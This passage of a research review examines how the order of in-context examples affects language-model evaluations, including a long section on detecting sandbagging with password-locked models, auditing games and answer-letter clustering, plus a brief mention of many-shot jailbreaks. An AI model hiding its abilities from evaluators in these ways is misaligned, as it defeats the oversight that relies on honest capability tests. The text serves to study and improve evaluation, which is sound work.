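Four points is small compared with what evaluators gain from other methods. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. The AI Security Institute's list of techniques includes giving a model tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and using scaffolds that let the model refine its work. It compares the improvement from such techniques to the improvement from training with 5 to 20 times as much computation. The DeepMind report cites a 2024 study that used tools, chains of thought and other techniques to raise scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, although a ratio that large is possible only when the initial score is low.

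These comparisons are rough, because each changes several things at once and none varies the order of examples. But the maths results in *PLR* support the same conclusion. With eight examples in an unsearched order, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.3% on GSM8K, and the learned distribution raised this to 39.8%. Li and colleagues got an average of 58.9% from the base version of the same model, also with eight examples. Something else about the setup, perhaps the wording of the prompt or the room the model had to reason, probably lowered the score far more than the order did.

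Fine-tuning a model on the examples can make their order in the prompt irrelevant, because the model may no longer need to see them there. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommended at least basic fine-tuning, along with the best available tools and scaffolding. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that training on a few good demonstrations often restored abilities that prompting could barely elicit.

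More recent guidance also focuses mostly on factors other than example order. In May 2026, OpenAI advised outside evaluators to choose a harness (the software that runs the model through a test) that suits the task, citing GPT-5.5, whose results on simulated computer networks changed materially with the harness. The International Network notes that more reasoning effort generally improves performance, particularly in advanced mathematics. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company safety framework that lists "prompt optimization" alongside fine-tuning, tools and teams of several models. A search over example orders would count as prompt optimization.

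An evaluator with limited time should therefore try only about ten orders. In the example above, ten orders give about 60% of the real lead that 128 orders give, with 8% of the queries. The main reason to try even ten is that a model occasionally scores very badly with a particular order, as Llama 8B did on DBPedia. An evaluator who used only that order could have reported that the model was bad at a task it could do. If all ten orders score within a few points of one another, such a mistake is unlikely.

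### Tests with no examples, and agents

Example order may matter less for the strongest models. Evaluators often give them a question with no worked examples, or test them as agents that use tools over many steps, and a prompt without examples has no order to choose. This objection is plausible, though none of the studies here counts how many current tests still include examples. The International Network leaves agent tests largely to other guidance.

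Agents' prompts can also contain examples. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) points out that smolagents, a framework for building agents, includes worked examples in its standing prompt. The developers of such a framework have chosen an order for the examples, whether or not they tested others, and every model that runs in the framework sees them in that order.

An agent's own history may also act as a set of examples. After hours of work, its context may hold dozens of past attempts, each with a problem, some steps and an outcome. Results from *DSMentor* and *Switch-SWE* suggest that an agent's earlier tasks can affect its later work. The DeepMind report also describes many-shot jailbreaks, which fill a long prompt with examples to get a model past its safety training, and cites preliminary evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to them. So examples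 in long prompts can still sway large models. This evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments shuffled a fixed set of past attempts and measured the effect.

Many histories can't sensibly be shuffled. When an agent makes a second attempt because the first one failed, the order of the attempts carries information. Reordering only makes sense for a history of finished, unrelated tasks, such as an agent's saved notes from previous jobs.

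Even if order matters there, searching for a good one would rarely be worthwhile, because agent tests tend to be small and expensive. Suppose a test has 50 tasks, and on 25 of them the agent is as likely to succeed as to fail. Chance alone then gives the score a standard deviation of 5 points. If the real differences between orders are as large as in the earlier example, the best of ten orders would appear to be about 8 points better than average, but it would be only 0.9 points better on new tasks.

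## Sandbagging detection and order effects

A model sandbags when it conceals an ability by performing below it on an evaluation. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where developers may take a low score as a sign that a model is safe to release. Evaluators often look for sandbagging by changing the prompt. If a different prompt raises a low score, they conclude that the model had the ability and was withholding it.

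If a model solves a problem after its prompt is changed, it is able to solve that problem, unless the new prompt gives the answer away. But a rise in score doesn't show that the model was withholding anything, because an honest model's score also rises when its in-context examples happen to be in a better order. Before treating a rise as suspicious, an evaluator has to know how much an honest model's score would rise after the same change.

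### How large a rise has to be

Suppose an honest model's accuracy across orders follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, about the average that Li and colleagues measured. The difference between two random orders then has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points. The table shows how often a change of order alone would raise accuracy by a given amount over the first order tested.

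| Compared with the first order | Size of the rise | Chance in an honest model |
|---|---|---|
| One new order | at least 4 points | 8% |
| The best of ten new orders | at least 4 points | 34% |
| One new order | at least 15 points | under 1 in 10 million |

A 4-point rise is weak evidence of sandbagging, especially if the evaluator tried several orders to find it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models sandbag, and 30 of those 50 would show a 4-point rise when an evaluator tries ten new orders. About 325 of the 950 models that don't sandbag would show one too. Only about 8% of the models with a 4-point rise would be sandbagging, compared with 5% of all the models.

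Evaluators tend to look harder at a model whose first score was disappointing, which makes false alarms more likely. If the first order happened to score 2 points below the mean, the best of ten new orders will beat it by about 5 points on average.

Suppose the evaluator keeps the same ten orders but changes the instruction, and the score rises by about 15 points in every order. Order can't explain the rise, because each order is compared with itself. Even an average rise of 4 points over the ten orders would be hard to attribute to order, since the effects of individual orders mostly average out. In both cases the new instruction made a difference, but it may have been clearer, so the rise doesn't establish that the model was sandbagging.

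The 2 points are an average, and some models that aren't sandbagging vary far more. On DBPedia, Llama 8B's best order beat its average order by more than 30 points, though nobody had trained the model to underperform. A reference spread has to come from the same task and from a model of similar ability. Otherwise, a rise of 15 or even 30 points between two orders could still be ordinary order sensitivity.

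### The auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well evaluators can tell sandbagging from a real lack of ability. One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked, meaning the team had trained them to underperform unless the prompt contained a set string. The researchers could use the password to confirm that these models still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, though two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of an argument.

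A second team had to find the sandbaggers. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models and at 25% for Cedar, a sandbagger, which it named as the only model fit to deploy.

In the second phase the team had another 80 hours and could train the models, and it got two of the five right. It caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but it changed its mind about Oak, the sandbagger it had caught before. (The rules rewarded confident answers, so the stated probabilities are probably exaggerated.)

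Most of the first-phase predictions came from prompting. The evaluators tried 16 additions to the standard prompt, including a prayer, a psalm, instructions to do badly, and an invitation to be the mathematician John von Neumann. They reasoned that a prayer shouldn't help an honest model, so a higher score after one would be suspicious. But irrelevant text raised honest models' scores too. Different honest models also responded to different prompts, so the small honest model the team had for comparison was a poor guide.

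After the game, the researchers repeated the analysis with more questions. Average rises did not differ significantly between tasks where a model was sandbagging and tasks where it wasn't.

With so many comparisons, some false alarms were inevitable. The final game had 21 pairings of a model with a task, so testing 16 prompts on each gave 336 comparisons. If no prompt had any real effect, about 17 would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. Even the team's correct suspicion of Oak rested on a rise of 8 points on a hacking test with 78 tasks, or about six tasks. In an earlier trial game, one prompt raised a sandbagger's score by a statistically significant 10 points, but the result did not consistently replicate.

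These prompts differed in wording, not in the order of their examples. Reordering the examples would add chances for an honest model's score to rise, and an evaluator who varied both wording and order would need to count the chances from both.

The clearest false alarm came from an in-context example. Maple, one of the honest models, won or drew only 5% of its tic-tac-toe games against a perfect opponent. After the evaluators put one successful game in its prompt, its score rose to 48%, and they took this as strong evidence of sandbagging. Part of the rise came from the example showing Maple how to enter its moves correctly. The opponent also always replied in the same way, so Maple could succeed by copying the example's moves. The researchers had made Maple from a model that scored 4%, so Maple's low score was not a sign of concealment.

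A rise of 43 points is far too large for the 2-point reference spread to explain, yet it did not come from sandbagging. After ruling out order, the evaluator also has to check whether the new prompt taught the model something.

Prompting became informative when the researchers compared each model with the version they had made it from. The sandbagging models generally improved more with new prompts than their originals did. Outside evaluators can rarely make this comparison because they rarely have an equally capable version that they know to be honest.

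### Training on one example

Training was much better at restoring performance. For each task, the evaluators took one problem that the model found hard, together with a correct solution from a stronger model. They fine-tuned the model on this single example many times and kept the checkpoint with the highest test score. Cedar then did better on every task than it did with its password. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking test, but a later run raised its score by about 35 points.

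Oak's password raised the same score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point rise did not come from the kind of hidden ability that the password unlocked. An evaluator who attributed the whole rise to sandbagging would have overestimated how much ability Oak was withholding.

Honest models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the small comparison model gained 10 points on a group of reasoning tasks. Some of this may be luck, because picking the highest-scoring stage of training inflates the score, just as picking the highest-scoring order of examples does.

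Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Removing it may be enough for a test of a dangerous ability, since the evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do. A developer who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its evaluators still needs to tell the two kinds of rise apart.

The result is less reassuring about models that might choose when to underperform. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same base model, and password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that make this choice.

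### Examples in the prompt or in training

An evaluator with a few correct solutions can put them in the model's prompt or fine-tune the model on them. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* found that fine-tuning on a single solution often recovered most of the hidden ability in tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, fine-tuning took a few hundred solutions, and in-context examples were sometimes not enough.

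That failure arose partly because the MMLU prompts used for locking already contained one correctly answered question, so the model learned to answer badly even after seeing a correct example. The study describes its models as poorly suited to judging methods that rely on prompting.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) cites a similar advantage for training in *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025). In that study, fine-tuning brought out hidden abilities, but adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity did not.

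A more recent comparison had mixed results. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told four models to underperform on MMLU. They then either put five correctly answered questions in the prompt or fine-tuned a small add-on to the weights on four such questions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

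| Model | Told to underperform | With five examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning on four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 15.6 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 73.0 | 57.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 20.0 | 74.5 |

Fine-tuning raised every model's score, with standard deviations of 5 to 12 points between runs. The in-context examples restored Qwen3's performance and made Mistral's worse. The other two models gained about 4 points, no more than a favorable order of examples could add in the worked case above. Checking only for a large rise after adding examples would have caught one of the four underperforming models.

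Niyigaba and colleagues also tested two types of model from *The Elicitation Game*, each in two versions. Five in-context examples worked better than the same kind of fine-tuning on ordinary password-locked models, with 57.8% versus 39.2% in one version and 51.4% versus 21.5% in the other. Fine-tuning worked better on models whose training had also altered their internal activity, with 55.2% versus 26.8% and 34.0% versus 28.1%.

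The weak results for fine-tuning on the locked models may not conflict with the 2024 study. All the benchmarks here are multiple-choice, and in that study fine-tuning needed a few hundred examples on that format. The main runs here used only four examples.

Training is the better default, but in-context examples are also worth trying, because each method worked on some models where the other did poorly. Niyigaba and colleagues report no results for different orders of the five examples, so it is unclear whether another order would have worked on Mistral, or how much of the small gains in GPT-OSS and Llama came from the order used.

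### Crowding onto one letter

Researchers have also looked for signs of sandbagging in the answers a model picks. This work varies the order of answer options rather than the order of in-context examples. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) gave three small models 2,000 questions with ten options each. Each model answered both honestly and under an instruction to underperform, with the options in their original positions and again after rotation.

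Llama-3-8B followed the instruction, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. Its answers also became concentrated on a few letters. Their entropy, scaled so that 1 means the model picks all ten letters equally often, fell from 0.972 to 0.681, and the model chose E for 51.2% of the questions. It still chose E for 49.9% after rotation put different content at every letter. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

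Cacioli's preregistered main test nevertheless failed. It required the model to pick the same letter before and after rotation on more than half of the questions, but the model did so on 37.3%. Two independent draws from the model's uneven letter distributions would match about 31% of the time, so the letter it chose before rotation only weakly predicts the letter it chose afterward. The preference for E is much clearer in the overall letter counts than in individual answers.

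The other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, barely changed their accuracy when told to underperform, so the finding rests on one model.

In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) later found the same sign in models they had trained to hit chosen lower scores on four-option questions. In the most extreme case, 97% of a Qwen model's new errors were on the letter D. Two Llama models' errors were concentrated on A instead. At a less extreme setting, the Qwen model chose D for 66.5% of the questions even after the researchers reordered the options. A smaller, genuinely weak model never had more than 27% of its errors on one letter.

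This looks like a useful warning sign, but Lu and colleagues found that an unlucky order of in-context examples can produce it in honest models too. Cacioli notes that the rate of false alarms is unknown. It would probably be higher when worked examples come before the test questions.

Calibration doesn't distinguish the two cases either. Gan and colleagues estimated the average shift towards D on half of the questions and subtracted it on the other half, much as batch calibration does. This recovered 52 to 59% of the lost accuracy, but the same correction also helps honest models with a label bias, so its success doesn't show where the bias came from.

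When a model's answers cluster on one letter, reordering the in-context examples would help distinguish sandbagging from an unintentional label bias. If the favoured letter changes between orders, or the clustering disappears in most of them, an unintentional bias is the more likely cause. If the answers cluster on the same letter in every sampled order, example order is not the cause, though a fixed preference for that letter still could be.

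A score far below chance is harder to explain by example order. An unlucky order can make a model ignore the question, but a model that ignores four-option questions still gets about 25% right. When Gan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to perform at 20% of its ability, it scored 1.2%, which requires recognising the right answers to avoid them. But this sign is often absent. In an earlier pilot by Cacioli, none of 12 combinations of small models and conditions fell significantly below chance.

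### The missing experiment

None of these sandbagging studies reports reordering a fixed set of in-context examples for a model known to underperform. A direct test may exist elsewhere, but none turned up. The experiment would be simple to run with open models, because researchers can make the underperformers themselves. It needs four groups, all with the same example sets in the same sampled orders:

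- a password-locked model without its password
- the same model with its password
- the original model, before locking
- an honest weaker model that scores about as low as the locked one

Scores near chance have little room to vary, so a locked model could look steadier than its original merely because it scores lower. Comparing the locked model with a weaker honest model that performs at the same level removes this difference in scores.

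Testing the four groups with five sets of eight examples, 20 orders of each set and 500 questions would take 200,000 queries. This is enough to distinguish a spread of 2 points from a spread of 3. The researchers would also need a run without examples, to see whether the examples cause the models to show some of their hidden ability, and repeated runs if the models' outputs are partly random.

Researchers would then compare the average score and the spread across orders. If the password-locked model scores low in every order and varies about as much as the weaker model, reordering can't expose it, and a steady low score is no evidence of honesty. If a few orders bring it close to the score it gets with the password, reordering is somewhat useful for eliciting hidden ability. The honest groups would show how often a model is falsely flagged under the rule that the best of ten orders must beat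 the first by 4 points.

Work on model internals gives some reason to expect reordering to cause large jumps in accuracy rather than small rises. In password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, Le and colleagues found that the lock works like a switch. Accuracy stayed low as they changed one internal quantity, until that quantity passed a threshold close to its value in honest behaviour. Reordering examples should therefore leave the model locked unless it moves this quantity far enough, in which case much of the hidden ability should appear at once. Scattered rises of 2 to 4 points would look more like ordinary order sensitivity.

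That prediction may hold only for locks made by fine-tuning. Le and colleagues found that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each leave a different internal trace, so the experiment should also include models that are only prompted to underperform.

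## Order effects and reproducible safety evaluations

A safety test is more useful if another evaluator can repeat it and reach the same conclusion. If the score depends on the order of the in-context examples, the second evaluator needs to know which order the first one used. Example order is one of many settings that can change a score, and most of the evidence from safety benchmarks is about the other settings.

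### Rankings that depend on the settings

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) measured how much an evaluator's ordinary choices can change a comparison between models. The study tested three open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) on five benchmarks with just under 300 questions each. It varied the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the model's word choice, the number of in-context examples (none, three or five) and the scoring method. Scoring either extracted the answer from the model's written response or took the answer option to which the model assigned the highest probability. After excluding settings that make no sense together, the study had 612 combinations of model, benchmark and settings.

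For each pair of models, a reversal is a setting in which the model that usually ranks lower came out ahead. The table gives the highest share of settings with a reversal among the three pairs, which can't exceed 50%. The last column counts how many of the six possible rankings of the three models appeared.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Settings | Largest share of reversals | Rankings seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
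| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | 48 | 47.9% | 5 of 6 |
| BBQ | social bias | 48 | 43.8% | 4 of 6 |
| ToxiGen | recognising implicit hate | 48 | 35.4% | 5 of 6 |
| XSTest | refusing harmless requests | 48 | 29.2% | 6 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | social bias | 12 | 25.0% | 3 of 6 |

On XSTest, each of the six possible rankings of the three models appeared in at least one of the 48 settings, so an evaluator could produce any ranking by changing the settings alone. However, some rankings were more common than others, and one disappeared when the researchers left out the most random level of word choice. Averaged over all settings, Mistral scored 85.1%, Qwen 80.3% and Yi 76.1%. The reversals on TruthfulQA are more troubling, because in one pair of models, each scored higher than the other in about half of the settings.

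Much of the TruthfulQA result comes from the scoring method. All 12 settings gave the same ranking when the researchers used only the models' probabilities for the answer options, but there were four different rankings when they used only written answers. The choice of setting could also affect whether a model passed a fixed threshold. Mistral scored above 50% on TruthfulQA in half of the settings and below it in the rest.

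Larger models' scores varied less on some benchmarks. In a smaller test with four settings and no examples, the gap between the highest and lowest XSTest scores was 34.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 6.8 for the 32-billion-parameter version. But on TruthfulQA, the larger model had the wider gap, at 63.1 points compared with 49.4.

The study also ran Qwen2.5-7B through three widely used evaluation packages with nominally the same setup. On TruthfulQA, it scored 46.0% in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, a spread of 21.7 points. On BBQ, which only two of the packages covered, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect, a gap of 22.7 points. Each package drew its own 300 questions, but this difference in sampling would typically account for only about 4 points. The packages also scored different things. For example, on TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness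 compared the probabilities of whole answers, while Inspect compared the probabilities of the letters A to D.

None of this measures the effect of example order. The package comparison used no examples. The main experiment varied the number of examples, but for each number it used a single random draw in a single order, so its results set neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of order. Order can matter in safety tests. Dai and Patel (2026) found in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* that the placement of examples changes how safety-trained models respond to requests.

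Order can also affect a score when a prompt is truncated. Because of a bug, an early version of the *SafetyRepro* software cut any prompt longer than 2,048 tokens at the end, which sometimes removed the test question. The corrected version cuts from the beginning, which keeps the question but removes the first examples, so the order determines which examples remain in the prompt. Fixing this bug and seven others changed one of the 612 scores by 51 points.

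### How evaluation packages order examples

Many evaluators never choose an order because their software does it for them. In lm-evaluation-harness, a task has no examples unless the user requests them. When the user does, the package picks examples at random by default, or takes the first few from a list if the task is configured that way, according to its *Task Configuration Reference*. The second method suits benchmarks such as MMLU that come with a standard list of examples. The package also runs each question once unless the user requests more runs.

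A seed is a number that starts a random process, so the same seed gives the same "random" choices. The lm-evaluation-harness *CLI Reference* lists 1234 as the default seed for choosing examples, so anyone who keeps the default should get the same draw. The package can also save every prompt and answer, but the user has to turn this on.

The *Task Class* code in lm-evaluation-harness calls the random sampler again for each test question, so under the default rule different questions can get different examples in different orders. A seed may therefore not be enough to reproduce a prompt. The code can split the questions among several processes, and if each process starts the same random sequence from the beginning, running a test on two processes instead of one would change which examples some questions get.

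Defaults also differ between tasks in the same package. Inspect Evals is a collection of tests for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's package. Its *GSM8K* test uses ten examples by default, sampled at random with seed 42, while its *MATH* test uses none. Reporting only "default settings" therefore describes a test incompletely, even when the reader knows which package the evaluator used.

These documents show what the software does, not what developers disclose in a system card, the public report that accompanies a new model. A label such as "5-shot" gives only the number of examples, so a reader judging a few-shot score in a system card should also look for the examples and their order (or the software version and seed), the number of orders tested, and the number of runs per question.

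### How many orders a test needs

A score from one order and one set of questions can be wrong in two ways. The order may be unusually good or bad for the model, and the questions may be unusually easy or hard. Averaging over more orders reduces the first error, and adding questions reduces the second. For P random orders and N questions, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured score and the model's true average) is roughly

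standard error = √( σ²/P + p(1 − p)/N )

Here p is the model's accuracy and σ is the standard deviation between orders, excluding variation due to chance. The formula also works for the share of requests a model refuses.

Suppose a model has 70% accuracy on 500 questions, and the standard deviation across example orders, σ, is 2 points. The variance from the questions is 0.7 × 0.3 / 500 = 0.00042, or 4.2 squared percentage points. The variance from a single order is 2² = 4. The standard error is then √(4 + 4.2), or 2.9 points. Averaging over ten orders reduces it to √(0.4 + 4.2), or 2.1 points.

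The number of example orders tested can affect a safety decision. If a model's true average is 3 points above a safety limit, it will score below the limit about 15% of the time when tested with one order and about 8% with ten.

Testing ten orders takes ten times as many queries as testing one, and whether that is worthwhile depends on σ. The table compares three values of σ at the same accuracy and number of questions. The smallest is the rough estimate given earlier for Qwen2.5-7B, and the largest is the spread Llama 8B showed on DBPedia.

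| Orders | σ = 0.6 | σ = 2 | σ = 8.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

When σ is 2 points, the first three orders give about 70% of the improvement that ten give, and going from ten orders to a hundred lowers the standard error by less than 0.1 points. One order is enough if order barely affects the model's scores, but even ten leave a large error if the effect is as large as it was on DBPedia. An evaluator can start with three to five orders and add more only if the scores differ by more than chance would explain.

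Adding questions doesn't reduce the error that comes from using a single order. If σ, the standard deviation of scores across orders, is 2 points, the standard error of a single-order test never falls below 2 points, however many questions it has. A test with 5,000 questions in one order has a standard error of 2.1 points, no better than a test with 500 questions in ten orders.

The formula slightly overstates the standard error of a score averaged over several orders, because averaging also reduces the variation from answers that change with the order. If correctness on a fifth of the 500 questions was decided by a separate coin flip for each order, the standard error with ten orders would be 1.9 points instead of 2.1.

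An evaluator can also use many orders without extra queries by splitting the 500 questions across the ten orders, with 50 in each. The effects of the orders still average out, and the standard error is still about 2.1 points. Using a new random order for every question removes almost all of the order term. The random sampler in lm-evaluation-harness does this if it makes a fresh draw each time it is called.

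*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) analyzed results from HELM, a benchmark that ran every question with three sets of in-context examples and averaged the scores. Testing a random sample of question-and-set combinations instead saved more than half of the computation with no loss of reliability. The study varied the sets of examples, not the order within a set, but the same reasoning applies to order.

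Splitting the questions among several example orders reveals little about how much the order matters. With 50 questions per order, each order's score has a standard error of about 6.5 points. An evaluator would notice a drop of 30 points, like the one on DBPedia, but not a difference of 4. Anyone who needs to know the worst case, or whether a rise in score suggests sandbagging, still has to run the full set of questions with each of several orders.

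### Comparing two models

Two models should be compared on the same questions, because a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) asked models to extract the rules from a prompt and scored how consistently they did so over repeated calls, with 1 as a perfect score. One MiniMax model averaged 0.96 over three prompts, and a later version averaged 0.70 over six. Both scored 1.00 on the only two prompts they had in common. The apparent gap came entirely from prompts that only one of the models had completed.

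The same logic applies to orders, but how much it helps depends on whether the same orders suit both models. Let r be the correlation between the two models' order effects. If r is 1, a good order raises both scores equally and the difference between them is unaffected. With the same P orders for both models, the part of the variance of the difference that comes from order is

2σ²(1 − r)/P

Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between two GPT-3 models, which suggests that r can be close to zero. The table compares several designs for two models with about 70% accuracy on 500 questions and a σ of 2 points. In designs where both models answer the same questions, exactly one model is assumed to be right on a fifth of the questions.

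| Questions | Orders | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| different | one each, different | 4.0 |
| same | one each, different | 3.5 |
| same | one, shared, r = 0.05 | 3.4 |
| same | one, shared, r = 0.8 | 2.4 |
| same | ten, shared, r = 0.05 | 2.2 |
| same | ten, shared, r = 0.8 | 2.0 |

When r is low, sharing one order hardly helps, and most of the improvement comes from using ten. A 5-point lead is about 1.5 standard errors with one shared order and 2.3 with ten, so only the ten-order design could provide reasonable evidence of a real difference.

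Using the same orders for both models is still worthwhile because it takes no extra effort, helps whenever r is above zero, and stops an evaluator from accidentally or deliberately giving one model a more favourable order.

Rankings of many models need the same care. Sarkar repeatedly resampled the prompts, scored all eight models on each new sample, and checked whether each model kept its place. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the samples, but each of the top two kept its place in only 68%, and four models in the middle kept theirs in 27 to 48%. The ranking therefore identified the worst model reliably but not the best. The same check would work for example order if an evaluator resampled the ten orders along with the questions and reported how often each model kept its rank.

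### A repeatable score can be unrepresentative

The easiest way to make a few-shot score repeatable is to publish one fixed order of the examples for everyone to use. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, every laboratory will then get the same score, but their agreement doesn't show that the score is typical of other orders. For example, if the published order gives 66% and the average across all orders is 70%, every laboratory will report a score four points below the average.

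If a model's scores vary across example orders with a standard deviation of 2 points, about one fixed order in three gives a score more than 2 points from the model's average, and one in twenty gives a score more than 4 points away. Repeating the test with the same order reproduces the error. A default seed that gives every question the same examples in the same order can repeat this error across a whole field. A standard order may also favour one family of models for years, and developers who know the order can choose the model version that scores best with it.

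An evaluation can use randomly drawn example orders and still be reproducible. The evaluator draws ten orders before seeing any scores, publishes them, and uses them for every model. Others can then reproduce the result exactly, and the average score is close to the expected score for a new random order. To check that the result doesn't depend on those ten orders, someone else can draw ten new ones. If the standard deviation across orders is 2 points and the questions are the same, the two averages should typically differ by about 0.9 points. A much larger difference would suggest that the first evaluator chose the orders selectively, or that something else in the setup changed.

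Even this average covers only random orders of one set of examples, not other examples or prompt wordings. *SafetyRepro* shows that some of these other choices can change a score by tens of points, so an evaluator with a limited budget shouldn't spend all of it on example order.

Random word choice also affects safety scores. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests five times on the same models. The scores varied enough that chance differences in a single run could change a researcher's interpretation. An evaluator who already plans to run each question five times can use a different example order in each run, which averages out variation from both order and word choice without adding runs.

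Li, Fan and Zhuang propose a disclosure card for benchmark scores. It lists the settings, the score, the range of scores under other named settings, and what the evaluator did not vary. The card has an entry for the number of examples but no separate one for their order, although the planned data release for *SafetyRepro* includes the examples and their order. Li, Fan and Zhuang acknowledge that an evaluator could still make a score look stable by choosing which other settings to include.

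For example order, a few lines would be enough:

```
Accuracy: 70.2% (standard error 2.1 points)
Questions: 500, same for all models
Examples: 8, fixed set, published with the prompts
Orders: 10, drawn at random before scoring, same for all models
Standard deviation across orders: 2.2 points
Runs: 1 per question and order, no randomness in word choice
Model version and test date: stated
```

Readers can use the standard deviation across orders to work out what the standard error would have been with fewer orders, although that deviation includes some chance variation. The line about when the evaluator drew the orders shows that 70.2% is an average over random orders, not the result of a search.

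Sarkar also recommends publishing the raw output of every run. Four of the eight models in that study became unavailable within ten weeks of the measurements, so nobody can run the original test again. With the saved prompts and answers, others can still check the scoring and recalculate the spread across orders, but they can't test new orders on the withdrawn models.
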